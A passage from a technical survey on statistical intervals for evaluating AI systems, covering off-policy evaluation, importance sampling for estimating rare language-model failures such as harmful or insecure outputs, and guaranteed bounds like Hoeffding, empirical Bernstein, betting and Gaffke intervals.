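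### Replacing weights with a model of the environment

An evaluator can avoid trajectory weights by estimating how the environment responds to each action. The direct method uses the recorded data to estimate the probability of each next state and the expected reward, then calculates how the new policy would do in this estimated environment. Fitted Q-evaluation, a closely related method, works backward from the end of an episode to estimate the total reward that follows each action in each state.

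These methods can combine parts of different episodes. In the ten-step example, about half the recorded actions at every step are the first action, so the data contain plenty of information about the new policy's action at each step, even if no episode follows that policy throughout. Hanna and colleagues recommend a model when the new policy is deterministic, because an episode's weight falls to zero if the old policy took even one different action. A model may also be the only option when nobody knows the old policy's probabilities, as with records of doctors' treatment decisions.

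Bootstrap intervals for model-based estimates also undercover when the dataset is small. Kostrikov and Nachum found severe undercoverage on Frozen Lake with fewer than 50 episodes, although coverage came close to nominal as the data grew. Resampling a small dataset usually understates the variance, as it does with a handful of training runs.

Before resampling, their remedy adds two copies of every observation to the data, one with the reward raised by a quarter of the standard deviation of the observed rewards and one with it lowered by the same amount. This brought coverage on small datasets close to nominal, and usually slightly above it. But they chose that amount because it worked in their own test environments, and another task may need a different one.

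Hao, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference*, found the same pattern with nominal 90% intervals on Cliff Walking, another small grid world. The intervals undercovered with only 10 episodes, but coverage approached 90% with more episodes. The intervals were also much narrower than those from a concentration bound. Hao and colleagues advise using the bootstrap only with more than 50 episodes.

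Fifty episodes were enough partly because the old and new policies were similar. In one of the Cliff Walking tests, the old policy took a random action only 10% of the time, so about 35% of ten-step stretches would contain no random action. In the ten-step example, only 1 in 1,024 stretches would match the new policy by chance. The more the policies differ, the more episodes an evaluator needs.

The two papers disagree about what to resample. Kostrikov and Nachum resampled individual transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Hao and colleagues argue that transitions in the same episode are dependent, so the bootstrap should draw whole episodes. This is the cluster bootstrap with episodes as clusters. In their Cliff Walking experiment, resampling episodes closely reproduced the true distribution of the errors, while resampling transitions gave a highly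 irregular and incorrect one. (Hao and colleagues also propose a "subsampled bootstrap", but it serves to save computing time and does not address heavy tails.)

More data does not help if the model has the wrong form. In CliffWorld, Hanna and colleagues fitted one model that could represent the true dynamics and another that could not. The second model's lower bound settled too low. This error happened to be in the safe direction, but they warn that a different wrong model could make the bound too high. As with METR's time-horizon curves, resampling can't reveal such an error.

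A model also has to extrapolate to actions that the old policy never took. Kostrikov and Nachum proved that, with bounded rewards, their bootstrap intervals become accurate in large samples if every state-action pair the new policy might reach has at least some minimum probability in the data. They note that this condition almost never holds with continuous states or actions. They can restore the guarantee by pulling the model toward fixed default assumptions, but the interval then covers a biased version of the return. On HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, some of the resulting intervals missed the true return.

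### Testing more than one policy

Developers usually have several candidate policies. If they use the same recorded data to choose the best-looking policy and to compute its lower bound, they favor policies that look better in those data than they are. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues therefore used a fifth of the episodes to choose one candidate and the rest to test it. Testing two policies on the same data and accepting any that pass can raise the probability of approving a bad one from 5% to 10%.

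The risk of approving a bad policy also accumulates when a system keeps improving its policy. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015) stated that the probability of approving at least one bad policy over $k$ rounds is at most twice the error rate allowed in each round. Thomas (2017) corrected this to $k$ times the rate in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. With 5% allowed per round, the limit is 50% after 10 rounds and 100% after 20, which is no guarantee. A developer who plans 20 rounds and wants a total risk of at most 5% has to use a 99.75% lower bound in each round. That bound depends on the extreme tail of the distribution, where the normal approximation and the bootstrap are least reliable.

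## Estimating rare language-model failures by importance sampling

An evaluator of a language model can choose the proposal, whereas off-policy evaluation is limited to the old policy's records. If the proposal fails more often than the original model, its failures get small weights instead of large ones, and a few hundred responses may then be enough to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. But this works only if the proposal fails in the same ways as the original model, and the evaluator may not be able to tell from the sample whether it does.

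*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to estimate how likely a model is to answer a given harmful request. The main test used 313 requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them when it always picked its most probable next token. When it generated 10,000 random responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

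Their method has four steps:

1. Alter the model so that it gives harmful answers more often.
2. Draw $k$ responses to the request from the altered model.
3. Let a judge model mark each response as harmful ($h = 1$) or not ($h = 0$).
4. Add up the importance weights of the harmful responses and divide by $k$, where $p$ and $q$ are a response's probabilities under the original and the altered model:

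$$\hat P = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

The weight is again a product of one ratio per step, but each step is now a token instead of an action. Suppose a request has only one harmful answer, which the original model gives once in 10,000 responses and the altered model gives 20% of the time. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 0.0005. A sample of 1,000 responses from the altered model contains about 200 harmful answers, so the standard error is about 6% of the failure rate. Direct sampling from the original model would need 2.5 million responses for the same precision.

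The actual savings were smaller, because harmful answers vary and have different weights. Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from direct sampling. They tested five small open models on harmful requests, and two of those on sycophancy and made-up facts, comparing 500 to 1,000 weighted responses per request with 10,000 direct ones. The reported savings don't count the responses to a tenth of the StrongREJECT requests that they used to choose the altered model.

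This check covers only fairly common failures. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an estimated rate of 0.1%, with a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.05% to 0.18%. At lower rates, the direct count is too imprecise to confirm much. Angell and colleagues also excluded requests for which none of the 10,000 direct responses was harmful, which distorts the comparison. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, 10,000 direct responses include a harmful answer only about 10% of the time, and when they do, the estimate is at least ten times the true rate.

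Some of the weighted estimates are far below this range. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate was $5 \times 10^{-12}$, and for the most harmful of 25 rewordings it was 0.15%. Direct sampling could confirm only the second figure. The comparison tested the estimates but not the coverage of intervals around them.

### What mixing in the original model does

Responses that the original model gives much more often than the altered one still get large weights. An evaluator can limit these weights by drawing a share $\lambda$ of the responses from the original model, a technique called defensive mixing. The proposal becomes

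$$q_{\text{mix}}(x) = (1-\lambda)\,q(x) + \lambda\,p(x)$$

Since $q_{\text{mix}}(x)$ is never less than $\lambda p(x)$, no weight can exceed $1/\lambda$. With a share of 10%, the largest possible weight is 10. This cap also limits the damage from a badly chosen altered model, because for a rare failure the variance is at most about $1/\lambda$ times that of direct sampling. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) mixes whole test questions in this way, with shares from 10% to 50%, so the largest possible weight ranges from 10 down to 2.

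Angell and colleagues instead mix the two models at every token. Each token's ratio is then at most $1/\lambda$, but the weight of a response with $T$ tokens is the product of all these ratios:

$$w(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{(1-\lambda)\,q(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + \lambda\,p(x_t \mid x_{<t})} \le \left(\frac{1}{\lambda}\right)^{T}$$

For a response of 100 tokens and an equal mix, the cap is about $10^{30}$. Even if the original model makes up 90% of the mix at every token, the cap is about 38,000. Typical weights are much smaller, but the cap does little to limit a rare response that could dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues can also switch to the original model alone after a fixed number of tokens. The remaining ratios are then all 1, so only the early tokens count towards the cap. With an equal mix and a switch after 10 tokens, the cap is 1,024.

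Capping the weights limits overestimates, but the sample can still miss failures. Suppose the original model fails in a certain way in 1.2 of every 10,000 responses, and the altered model never fails that way. If an evaluator draws 1,000 responses, 10% of them from the original model, the chance that at least one of those 100 shows the failure is about 1.2%.

Keeping the weights stable remains a central difficulty in importance sampling. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) names it as one of two problems such methods must solve, along with making the failure frequent enough to observe.

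### When the sample misses the failures that matter

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, provide an unusually clear test because they also counted the rare failures directly. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write more secure code. They then amplified its failures by reversing the changes training had made to its token probabilities, and drew 1,024 programs from the amplified model to estimate the failure rates of the models before amplification. For comparison, they drew up to 200,000 programs directly from the unamplified models.

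They compared three estimators. Two reweight the amplified failures with the formula above and differ only in how strongly they amplify. One of these two sets the strength without judging any programs in advance, and the other sets it using a pilot sample of judged programs.

The third estimator, score extrapolation, uses no importance weights. It assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes in a straight line with the strength of amplification. The token probabilities of the sampled failures show how quickly those failures become more likely as amplification increases, and their average gives the slope $\hat s$. If a share $\hat P_*$ of programs fails at strength $\alpha_*$, the estimate for a model at strength $\beta$ is

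$$\hat P(\beta) = \hat P_*\, e^{(\beta-\alpha_*)\hat s}$$

Of the 41 failure rates, 37 had extrapolated estimates within a factor of three of the direct count. For 29 of the 41, the model had to write just a short expression that could fail in only one way. Reweighting also worked well on these, and with the pilot sample it was typically off by a factor of 1.19. The other 12 rates were for complete functions, which can fail in several ways.

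Reweighting greatly underestimated the failure rate for one of these functions, which involved the starting value of an encryption routine. In the direct count, 21 of 175,104 programs failed, or 1.2 in 10,000. Amplification produced many more failures, 309 in 1,024 programs, but the reweighted estimate was only 1.3% of the directly counted rate, with a bootstrap interval from 0.8% to 2%.

None of the failing programs from the direct count appeared among the amplified failures. The amplified model failed often, but in forms that the original model almost never produced. Resampling could not add the forms that were missing, so the interval did not reflect the error. Most of the interval's width came from the direct count, because a count of 21 failures has a margin of error of about ±43%, while 309 equally weighted failures would have a margin of only ±9%.

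The likely reason is that amplification brings back the failures that training had suppressed, while a trained model's remaining failures are mostly those that training did not affect. This happened in another task, which converted files from one format to another. Training taught the model to use a safe loading function, and amplification made it use the unsafe one again. In the direct counts for two of the trained models, every failing program used the safe function but did not catch an error. (The benchmark counts these programs as failures, although they do not show unsafe loading.)

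The table shows the six functions and training stages for which at least one of the three 95% intervals excludes the direct count. A ratio of 1 means the estimate equals the direct count, and bold marks intervals that exclude 1. The column "Failure forms sampled" gives the share of directly observed failures whose program also appeared among the amplified failures. The paper calls this share "coverage", which is unrelated to the coverage of an interval.

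| Task and training stage | Direct count, per 10,000 | Failure forms sampled | Reweighting | Reweighting with pilot | Score extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, later | 1.2 | 0% | **0.013 (0.008–0.02)** | **0.016 (0.01–0.026)** | 1.31 (0.75–2.31) |
| File conversion, later | 0.8 | 12% | **0.041 (0.021–0.091)** | **0.055 (0.015–0.14)** | **0.12 (0.058–0.26)** |
| Encryption, earlier | 39 | 90% | 1.32 (0.85–2.11) | **1.55 (1.01–2.50)** | **5.03 (3.22–8.20)** |
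| Key size, later | 0.9 | 94% | 0.80 (0.50–1.33) | 0.86 (0.56–1.38) | **1.86 (1.15–3.07)** |
| Search patterns, later | 1.9 | 97% | 1.08 (0.58–1.91) | 0.70 (0.50–1.02) | **1.88 (1.28–2.81)** |
| File conversion, second training run | 81 | 100% | 1.05 (0.81–1.37) | 0.95 (0.77–1.20) | **1.52 (1.17–1.99)** |

Each estimator has 12 intervals. The number that exclude 1 is two for reweighting, three for reweighting with a pilot, and five for score extrapolation. With 95% coverage, fewer than one of the 12 would exclude 1 on average. But 12 cases are too few to measure coverage precisely. For reweighting, 10 of the 12 intervals include 1, which is 83%, with a Clopper-Pearson interval from 52% to 98%. This calculation treats the cases as independent, although some share samples. Reichherzer and colleagues also picked the tasks by hand, favoring those with several forms of failure.

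Score extrapolation missed most often, but by smaller factors. Its worst estimate was about 8 times too low, compared with 77 times for reweighting and 62 times for reweighting with a pilot. Its other four misses were overestimates, which are less dangerous in a safety evaluation. Its intervals do not account for errors in the straight-line assumption.

Reweighting can also overestimate the failure rate. In another file-conversion case, a single rare failure had such a large weight that the estimate was 11 times the direct count. The interval for this ratio, 0.19 to 52, included 1 but was so wide that it did little to narrow down the failure rate.

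Stronger amplification produces more failures but can make the estimate worse. In a separate experiment on the short expressions, Reichherzer and colleagues increased the amplification beyond the chosen strength. The typical error stayed small, at a factor of 1.33, but one estimate was 283 times too low. At a slightly lower strength, a single response had supplied 99.1% of the corresponding estimate, and the new sample did not include that response.

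### Why the effective sample size can look healthy

Evaluators often check importance weights with the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size for the failures in a sample equals the number of failures if all their weights are the same, and it approaches 1 if a single weight dominates. A low value is a useful warning, but a high value does not show that the estimate is reliable, because the formula uses only the weights in the sample.

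Suppose a model fails in 120 of a million responses, 2 of them in form A and 118 in form B. An altered model produces form A in 30% of its responses but form B in only 1 of 100,000. A failure of form A then has a weight of about 0.000007, and one of form B has a weight of 11.8. With 1,000 responses from the altered model, the likely results are:

| Form B failures in the sample | Probability | Estimated failures per million | Effective sample size |
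|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 2 | about 300 |
| One | 1% | about 11,800 | 1.0 |

The estimate is correct on average, but in 99% of evaluations it is a sixtieth of the true failure rate. In those evaluations all the failures have the same weight, so the effective sample size is as high as it can be. It drops to 1 only when form B appears, which is also the only time the bootstrap interval includes the true rate. A nominal 95% interval would therefore include the true rate in about 1% of evaluations.

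The average weight of all responses should be 1, but checking it does not reveal the problem either. Without form B, the expected average is 0.99988, and the average in a sample of 1,000 varies randomly by far more than the 0.00012 difference.

In the encryption case, the two reweighting estimators gave 1.3% and 1.6% of the direct count. Their close agreement was misleading because both amplified failures in the same direction and so missed the same forms. Without a direct count, the only warning would have been that score extrapolation gave an estimate 100 times as high. Reichherzer and colleagues recommend reporting the extrapolated estimate and using the reweighted one as a cross-check. An evaluator could detect the problem directly from the share of failure forms sampled, but can calculate that share only after finding the rare failures by direct sampling.

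An underestimate of a failure rate gives false reassurance. A developer who trusted the interval in the encryption case would expect about 1 to 2.4 insecure programs per million, while the direct count implies 120.

Reversing the score, so that safe responses count as 1, does not solve this problem for rare failures. In the example with forms A and B, the estimated share of safe responses would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a lower bound on that share could not rule out a failure rate of 3%. Direct sampling would do better, since 1,000 responses without a failure give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate.

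### How other methods checked their intervals

Three other methods from 2026 estimate rare failures, and their evidence on coverage differs a lot. Kim and colleagues measured coverage by repeating the evaluation. They used simple school mathematics problems in which the names and numbers varied, and counted a failure when most of a model's answers to a problem were wrong. These failures were concentrated in a few inputs. On one template, about 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, involved the fraction 2/7. Their method learns which inputs cause failures, samples them more often and reweights the results.

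The researchers calculated 99% intervals with the normal approximation and drew 100 sets of samples for each setting. They took the true value from a billion draws from a stored pool of model answers. For the same interval width, their importance-sampling method needed up to 156 times fewer samples than uniform sampling, but the saving was much smaller in most cases.

However, Kim and colleagues reported only settings in which measured coverage was within one percentage point of 99%, so the published intervals had to look good. With only 100 repetitions, some settings with poor coverage would also meet this criterion. A setting with a true coverage of 97% would pass 42% of the time, and one with 95% would pass 12% of the time. An evaluator with a new model has no true value to compare against, so they cannot tell which settings would fail.

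Large samples offer some protection against missing failures. With a million samples and a mixing share of 10%, about 100,000 inputs come from the original distribution. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite failed on about 0.03% of the inputs to one template, so these 100,000 inputs would include about 30 failures, whatever their form. With 1,000 samples and the same mixing share, only about 100 inputs would come from the original distribution, and they would usually include no failures.

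Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid an altered model altogether. Their method generates many responses in parallel from the original model and pauses at fixed points:

1. Group the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to end in a failure.
2. Within each group, draw responses to continue, so that promising ones are copied and many ordinary ones are dropped.
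3. Divide each group's total weight equally among its continuing responses.
4. At the end, add up the weights of the responses that failed.

The estimate is correct on average however the responses are grouped, but good grouping makes it more precise. Liu and colleagues also prove that the estimate approaches a normal distribution as the number of responses grows, which would justify normal intervals in large samples. In their main results, they report the spread over repeated runs but do not test the coverage of any interval.

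The spread of the estimates suggests that the samples were too small for normal-approximation confidence intervals. In one test, a tiny story-writing model produced a toxic story in 1.24 of 100,000 attempts. With 14,336 responses per run, one of the best versions of the method gave an average estimate of 1.29 per 100,000, with a standard deviation of 2.00. Because the estimates cannot be negative and their standard deviation is 1.6 times their mean, they are far from normally distributed. Direct sampling with the same number of responses would have a standard deviation of 2.9 per 100,000, so the method reduced the number of responses needed for the same precision by only about half.

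The same study shows another way the effective sample size can be misleading. When Liu and colleagues grouped the responses at random, the effective sample size was 4,085, by far the highest of any version. But 91% of the runs found no toxic story, and only about 0.1% of the responses were toxic. The effective sample size must therefore count mostly harmless responses, so it doesn't show how precise the estimated failure rate is.

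Liu and colleagues also retested the method of Angell and colleagues. On the toxic-story task, its estimates had a standard deviation of 3.72 per 100,000, higher than with direct sampling, so the 10- to 20-fold saving disappeared. On two categories of StrongREJECT requests, its estimates were 31% and 44% too low. But on those requests the altered model gave harmful answers less often than the original, although it was meant to give them more often. The retest shows that the saving depends on the choice of proposal, but it provides little evidence about how well the method works with a good one.

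A proposal can also become unsuitable when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues sampled very toxic stories, then lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same samples. The reweighted estimate from Angell's method was 58% too low for the widest definition, because the proposal had focused on the original, narrower one. Three of the four versions of the weighted-ensemble method gave estimates within about 2% of the reference value.

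*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses Markov chains, in which each new response is a modified version of the previous one. At each step, the current response is cut at a random point, the model writes a new ending, and the result is accepted or rejected by a rule that favors rare outcomes. The researchers combine samples from chains that favor rare outcomes to different degrees, then reweight the samples to match the original model's distribution. They used the method to estimate how often a small story-writing model produces text that is very hard to read.

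Successive responses in a chain are similar, so Dorman and colleagues resample whole chains, as in a cluster bootstrap, and calculate 96% percentile intervals from 100 resamples. But a chain takes time to move from ordinary responses to rare ones. If all the chains are too short, they share a bias that resampling cannot reveal.

Dorman and colleagues compared the full chains with their first halves rather than measuring coverage. Doubling the length changed the estimates by about half the interval's width, or slightly less. Some of this change is random, but it could also mean that a substantial bias remains. If the bias is inversely proportional to chain length, the systematic change from doubling equals the remaining bias. A bias of half the interval's width would reduce coverage from 96% to about 50%. The researchers warn that interpreting the intervals in terms of coverage "requires care",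 and they advise running longer chains rather than more of them, because additional chains of the same length would narrow the interval without reducing the bias.

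## Intervals guaranteed at any sample size, and their width

The Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees its coverage only for pass/fail results. Partial credit, episode costs and importance-weighted failures need other methods. Some of these methods also guarantee their coverage at any sample size if the evaluator knows the lowest and highest possible scores, but their intervals are wide.

### Why a guarantee needs a known limit

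Suppose an agent's cost per episode has no upper limit, and 500 test episodes all have zero cost. One episode in 10,000 might still have a cost of a million, which would make the average cost 100. Even then, all 500 test episodes would have zero cost 95% of the time. If the rare cost were a billion, the average would be 100,000, but 500 zeros would be just as likely. So for any finite upper bound on the average that a method gives after 500 zeros, some distribution has a higher average and still produces 500 zeros in at least 95% of evaluations.

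Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* that no method avoids this problem. Zhu and Duchi (2026) explain in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* that if a one-sided test of the mean has a false-positive rate of at most 5% for every distribution with a finite mean, it also has at most a 5% chance of detecting any real difference. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the result for intervals: without limits on the values, no method valid for every distribution can return intervals of finite length.

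Knowing a limit on the values on one side is enough to bound their mean on that side. Zhu and Duchi's lower bounds on the mean require only a known lowest value, so a developer who wants a lower bound on a new policy's return needs to know only the worst possible return. An evaluator who wants an upper bound on a failure rate from importance-weighted responses needs a cap on the weights or another restriction in its place. The methods in *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022), for example, allow unbounded values but need a known limit on the variance or a similar quantity, which evaluators seldom have.

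### The Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein bounds

Take $n$ independent scores between 0 and 1, where 1 is a failure, and let $\alpha$ be the permitted error, 0.05 for a 95% bound. Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 gives this upper bound on the true average:

$$U = \bar X + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

Here $\bar X$ is the observed average. The term $\ln(1/\alpha)$ grows slowly with the confidence level, from 3.0 at 95% to 4.6 at 99%. A two-sided interval uses $\ln(2/\alpha)$ instead. The $2n$ reflects the sample size and the largest variance that scores between 0 and 1 can have, which is 1/4. With 500 scores at 95% confidence, the margin is 5.5 percentage points whatever the scores are. That is 1.5 times the normal approximation's margin if half the responses fail, but much wider than necessary if almost none do.

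Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, replaced the largest possible variance with the observed variance $\hat V$:

$$U = \bar X + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V \ln(2/\alpha)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\alpha)}{3(n-1)}$$

The square-root term is small when the scores vary little. The last term covers the risk that the observed variance is too low because the sample contains none of the rare high scores. It keeps the bound above zero when every score is zero, and it shrinks as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. As *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains, the 2 in $\ln(2/\alpha)$ appears because the proof splits the permitted error between the average and the variance. When a test has no failures, the empirical Bernstein bound is lower than Hoeffding's only above about 50 trials.

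### Betting intervals

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, derive intervals from imaginary bets. For an upper bound on a failure rate, the procedure is:

1. Choose a candidate failure rate $m$ and start with one dollar.
2. Before each response, stake part of the money on the response being safe, at odds that would be fair if the failure rate were exactly $m$.
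3. Add the winnings or subtract the loss, and go on to the next response.
4. Exclude $m$ if the money reaches $1/\alpha$, or 20 dollars for a 95% bound.
5. Do this for every $m$. The bound is the highest rate that remains.

In a formula, the money after $n$ responses is

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[1+\lambda_i(m-X_i)\bigr]$$

Here $X_i$ is the score and $\lambda_i$ sets the stake, which may depend on earlier results but not on $X_i$. If $m$ is the true rate, the expected amount stays at one dollar. Ville's inequality then limits the probability of ever reaching 20 dollars to 1/20, so the procedure wrongly excludes the true rate in at most 5% of evaluations.

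For a candidate rate of 1%, staking everything multiplies the money by 1/0.99 after each safe response. After 500 safe responses, $1 has become $152, so the evaluator excludes 1%. For a candidate rate of 0.5%, it has become $12, so that rate is not excluded. The upper bound is 0.6%, the same as the Clopper-Pearson bound. But a single failure would lose all the money for every candidate rate, and the bound would be 100%. If the evaluator instead stakes half the money each time, the bound is 1.2% after 500 safe responses. If one of the 500 responses fails, it is 1.5%, compared with 0.9% for Clopper-Pearson.

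Waudby-Smith and Ramdas adapt the stakes to the scores seen so far and bet in both directions to get a two-sided interval. Hoeffding's and Bernstein's intervals are special cases of this approach, according to *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023).

### A guaranteed interval that is nearly as narrow as the normal one

In 2005, Norbert Gaffke proposed a test for the mean that leads to a different interval. Its upper limit works as follows:

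1. Add one imaginary observation with the highest possible score.
2. Give all $n+1$ scores random weights that add up to 1, with every combination of weights equally likely.
3. Compute the weighted average, and find the value that it stays below with a probability of 97.5%.

The lower limit uses the 2.5% point and an imaginary observation with the lowest possible score. Learned-Miller and Thomas conjectured in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019) that an interval of this kind has guaranteed coverage for all bounded distributions, and Vlassis and Thomas proved it in 2026. For pass/fail results, the limits equal the Clopper-Pearson limits. Ming, Ramdas and colleagues showed in *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026) that the interval becomes as narrow as the normal approximation's in large samples.

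How quickly this happens depends on the variance. In Ming and colleagues' simulations with 100 scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the Gaffke interval was about 8% wider than a normal interval computed from the true variance. With 100 scores concentrated around 0.5, it was 57% wider, because one imaginary extreme score matters more when the real ones vary little. With 1,000 such scores, it was 13% wider.

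Abraham (2026), in *Exact, narrow and fast*, compared nominal 95% intervals for scores of 0, ½ or 1 by listing every possible result. The coverage in the table is the lowest over 3,321 distributions, and the width is the average over the same distributions:

| Interval | Lowest coverage, 10 scores | Lowest coverage, 30 scores | Average width, 10 scores | Average width, 30 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
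| Gaffke | 96.3% | 95.4% | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Betting | 98.2% | 94.6% | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Hoeffding | 99.2% | 99.1% | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Student's t | 11.8% | 31.4% | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Wald | 11.8% | 31.4% | 0.38 | 0.24 |

The betting interval's 94.6% comes from approximations in the calculation. The low figures for Student's t and Wald come from samples in which all scores are equal. The rarest outcome in Abraham's grid has a probability of 1/80, and a sample of 30 scores includes it only 31.4% of the time. A finer grid would include rarer outcomes and push the lowest coverage towards zero.

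### Zero failures, with and without weights

The table gives one-sided 95% upper bounds on the failure rate after a test with no failures. The last column is for samples drawn from an altered model, with importance weights of at most 20. Each score then lies between 0 and 20, which makes the Gaffke, Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein bounds 20 times as high.

| Method | 20 trials | 500 trials | 10,000 trials | 500 trials, weights up to 20 |
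|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 13.9% | 0.6% | 0.03% | does not apply |
| Gaffke | 13.9% | 0.6% | 0.03% | 12% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 45% | 1.7% | 0.09% | about 35% |
| Hoeffding | 27% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 109% |

Hoeffding's bound is impractical for rare harm. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 requires 150 million trials without a failure with Hoeffding, compared with 86,000 with empirical Bernstein and 30,000 with Clopper-Pearson. When weights go up to 20, Hoeffding requires 60 billion trials, empirical Bernstein 1.7 million and Gaffke 600,000.

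A better formula could not lower the 12% upper bound. A distribution with a score of 20 in 0.6% of cases and 0 otherwise has an average of 12%, and it produces 500 zeros about 5% of the time. An upper bound below 12% would therefore be wrong too often for some distribution. The way the evaluator caps the weights leads to about the same limit. A cap of 20 means drawing 5% of the responses from the original model, or about 25 out of 500, and 25 responses without a failure give an upper bound of 11%.

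The altered model usually does produce failures, but observing them barely narrows the guaranteed bounds. In the earlier example, the original model gives a harmful answer in 1 of 10,000 responses and the altered model in 20%. If 5% of a sample of 1,000 responses come from the original model, the observed variance adds less than 0.002 percentage points to the empirical Bernstein bound, while the last term adds 17. The Gaffke bound is 6%, whereas 1,000 direct responses without a failure would give 0.3%. The guaranteed bounds are so wide because they allow for other failures, with weights near 20, that the sample may have missed. In the encryption case of Reichherzer and colleagues, such failures made up nearly all of the true rate.

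Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, apply the empirical Bernstein bound to weighted samples from simulated control systems. They want to bound the probability that a vehicle or drone violates a safety requirement when it starts from a random point in a set that a simplified model considers safe. Their method learns which starting points tend to fail and samples those more often. With $\bar Z$ and $\hat V_Z$ as the average and variance of the $N$ weighted failures and $W$ as the largest possible weight, the bound is

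$$P_{\text{fail}} \le \bar Z + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V_Z\ln(2/\alpha)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\alpha)}{3(N-1)}\,W$$

(The paper's theorem puts the last term under the square root by mistake, but the proof ends with this version.)

Dietrich and colleagues drew a million samples for a simulated quadrotor, 15% of them from the region prone to failure, which caps the weights at 1.18. At 99.9999% confidence, the weighted bound was 1.38% and the Clopper-Pearson bound from ordinary sampling was 1.43%, compared with a true rate of about 1.37%. In a cruise-control simulation with a true rate of 0.85%, the gap between the weighted bound and the true rate shrank roughly in proportion to $1/N$, while the gap for the ordinary bound shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. The faster rate cannot last as $N$ grows, because part of the sample always comes from the original distribution and mostly scores zero. The variance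 therefore never vanishes, and the $1/\sqrt N$ term eventually dominates.

These failures are common by the standards of language-model safety. At 95% confidence, the last term of the weighted empirical Bernstein bound alone is at least $8.6/N$, which is larger than an ordinary test's margin until that test has found about 18 failures. The bound can therefore improve on ordinary sampling only for failures that ordinary sampling would already find many times.

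### Looking at the results early

All the fixed-sample intervals assume that the evaluator chose the number of trials in advance. An evaluator who checks the results along the way and stops when they look convincing can be misled by random variation at each check. If someone computes a normal 95% interval after each of ten equal batches, at least one of the ten intervals misses the true value in about 19% of evaluations. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the coverage of a fixed-sample interval may fail under such stopping rules.

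A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each observation, that all contain the true value together with a probability of at least 95%. The evaluator can then stop at any time and for any reason. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a simple version that divides the permitted error $\delta$ among all possible sample sizes:

$$\delta_n = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}, \qquad b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}$$

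The interval after $n$ scores is the average plus or minus $b_n$, Hoeffding's interval with error probability $\delta_n$. Since $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, these error probabilities add up to $\delta$. After 500 scores, the interval extends 12.9 percentage points either way, compared with 6.1 for a single planned look. An evaluator who plans five looks can instead allow an error probability of 1% at each, and the interval then extends 7.3 points either way after 500 scores.

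Betting intervals need no such division, because Ville's inequality bounds the chance that the money reaches 20 dollars at any point. The 1.2% bound from staking half the money on 500 safe responses would hold even if the evaluator had watched every result and stopped whenever they liked. The Gaffke interval has no comparable guarantee.

Early stopping can save a lot of testing if the evaluator also chooses the most informative questions. The sequential method in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* uses earlier models' results to predict the new model's answers and choose the next question. Wrong predictions make the interval wider but do not invalidate it. *CELEUS* (2026), a related method, divides the permitted error between two sources of uncertainty: the benchmark questions the model has not yet answered, and the difference between the benchmark and the wider population.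 Answering every benchmark question removes only the first source.

### Wide guarantees or checked approximations

The argument for approximate intervals is that guaranteed ones can be too wide to inform a decision. In *Scoring What Matters*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) compared versions of a language model during training, using a judge model that scored responses from 1 to 10. With eight responses per model to each of 128 prompts, their best method measured the gains with a typical standard error of at most 0.04 points. A normal interval would extend about 0.08 points either way. With the same amount of data, the guaranteed interval from the paper's Hoeffding formula would extend 0.76 points either way, because the formula allows for differences between two scores anywhere from −9 to 9. The gain by the end of training was only 0.32 to 0.35 points, so the guaranteed interval could not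 show that the model had improved. The guaranteed intervals of Jordan and colleagues had the same problem in reinforcement learning.

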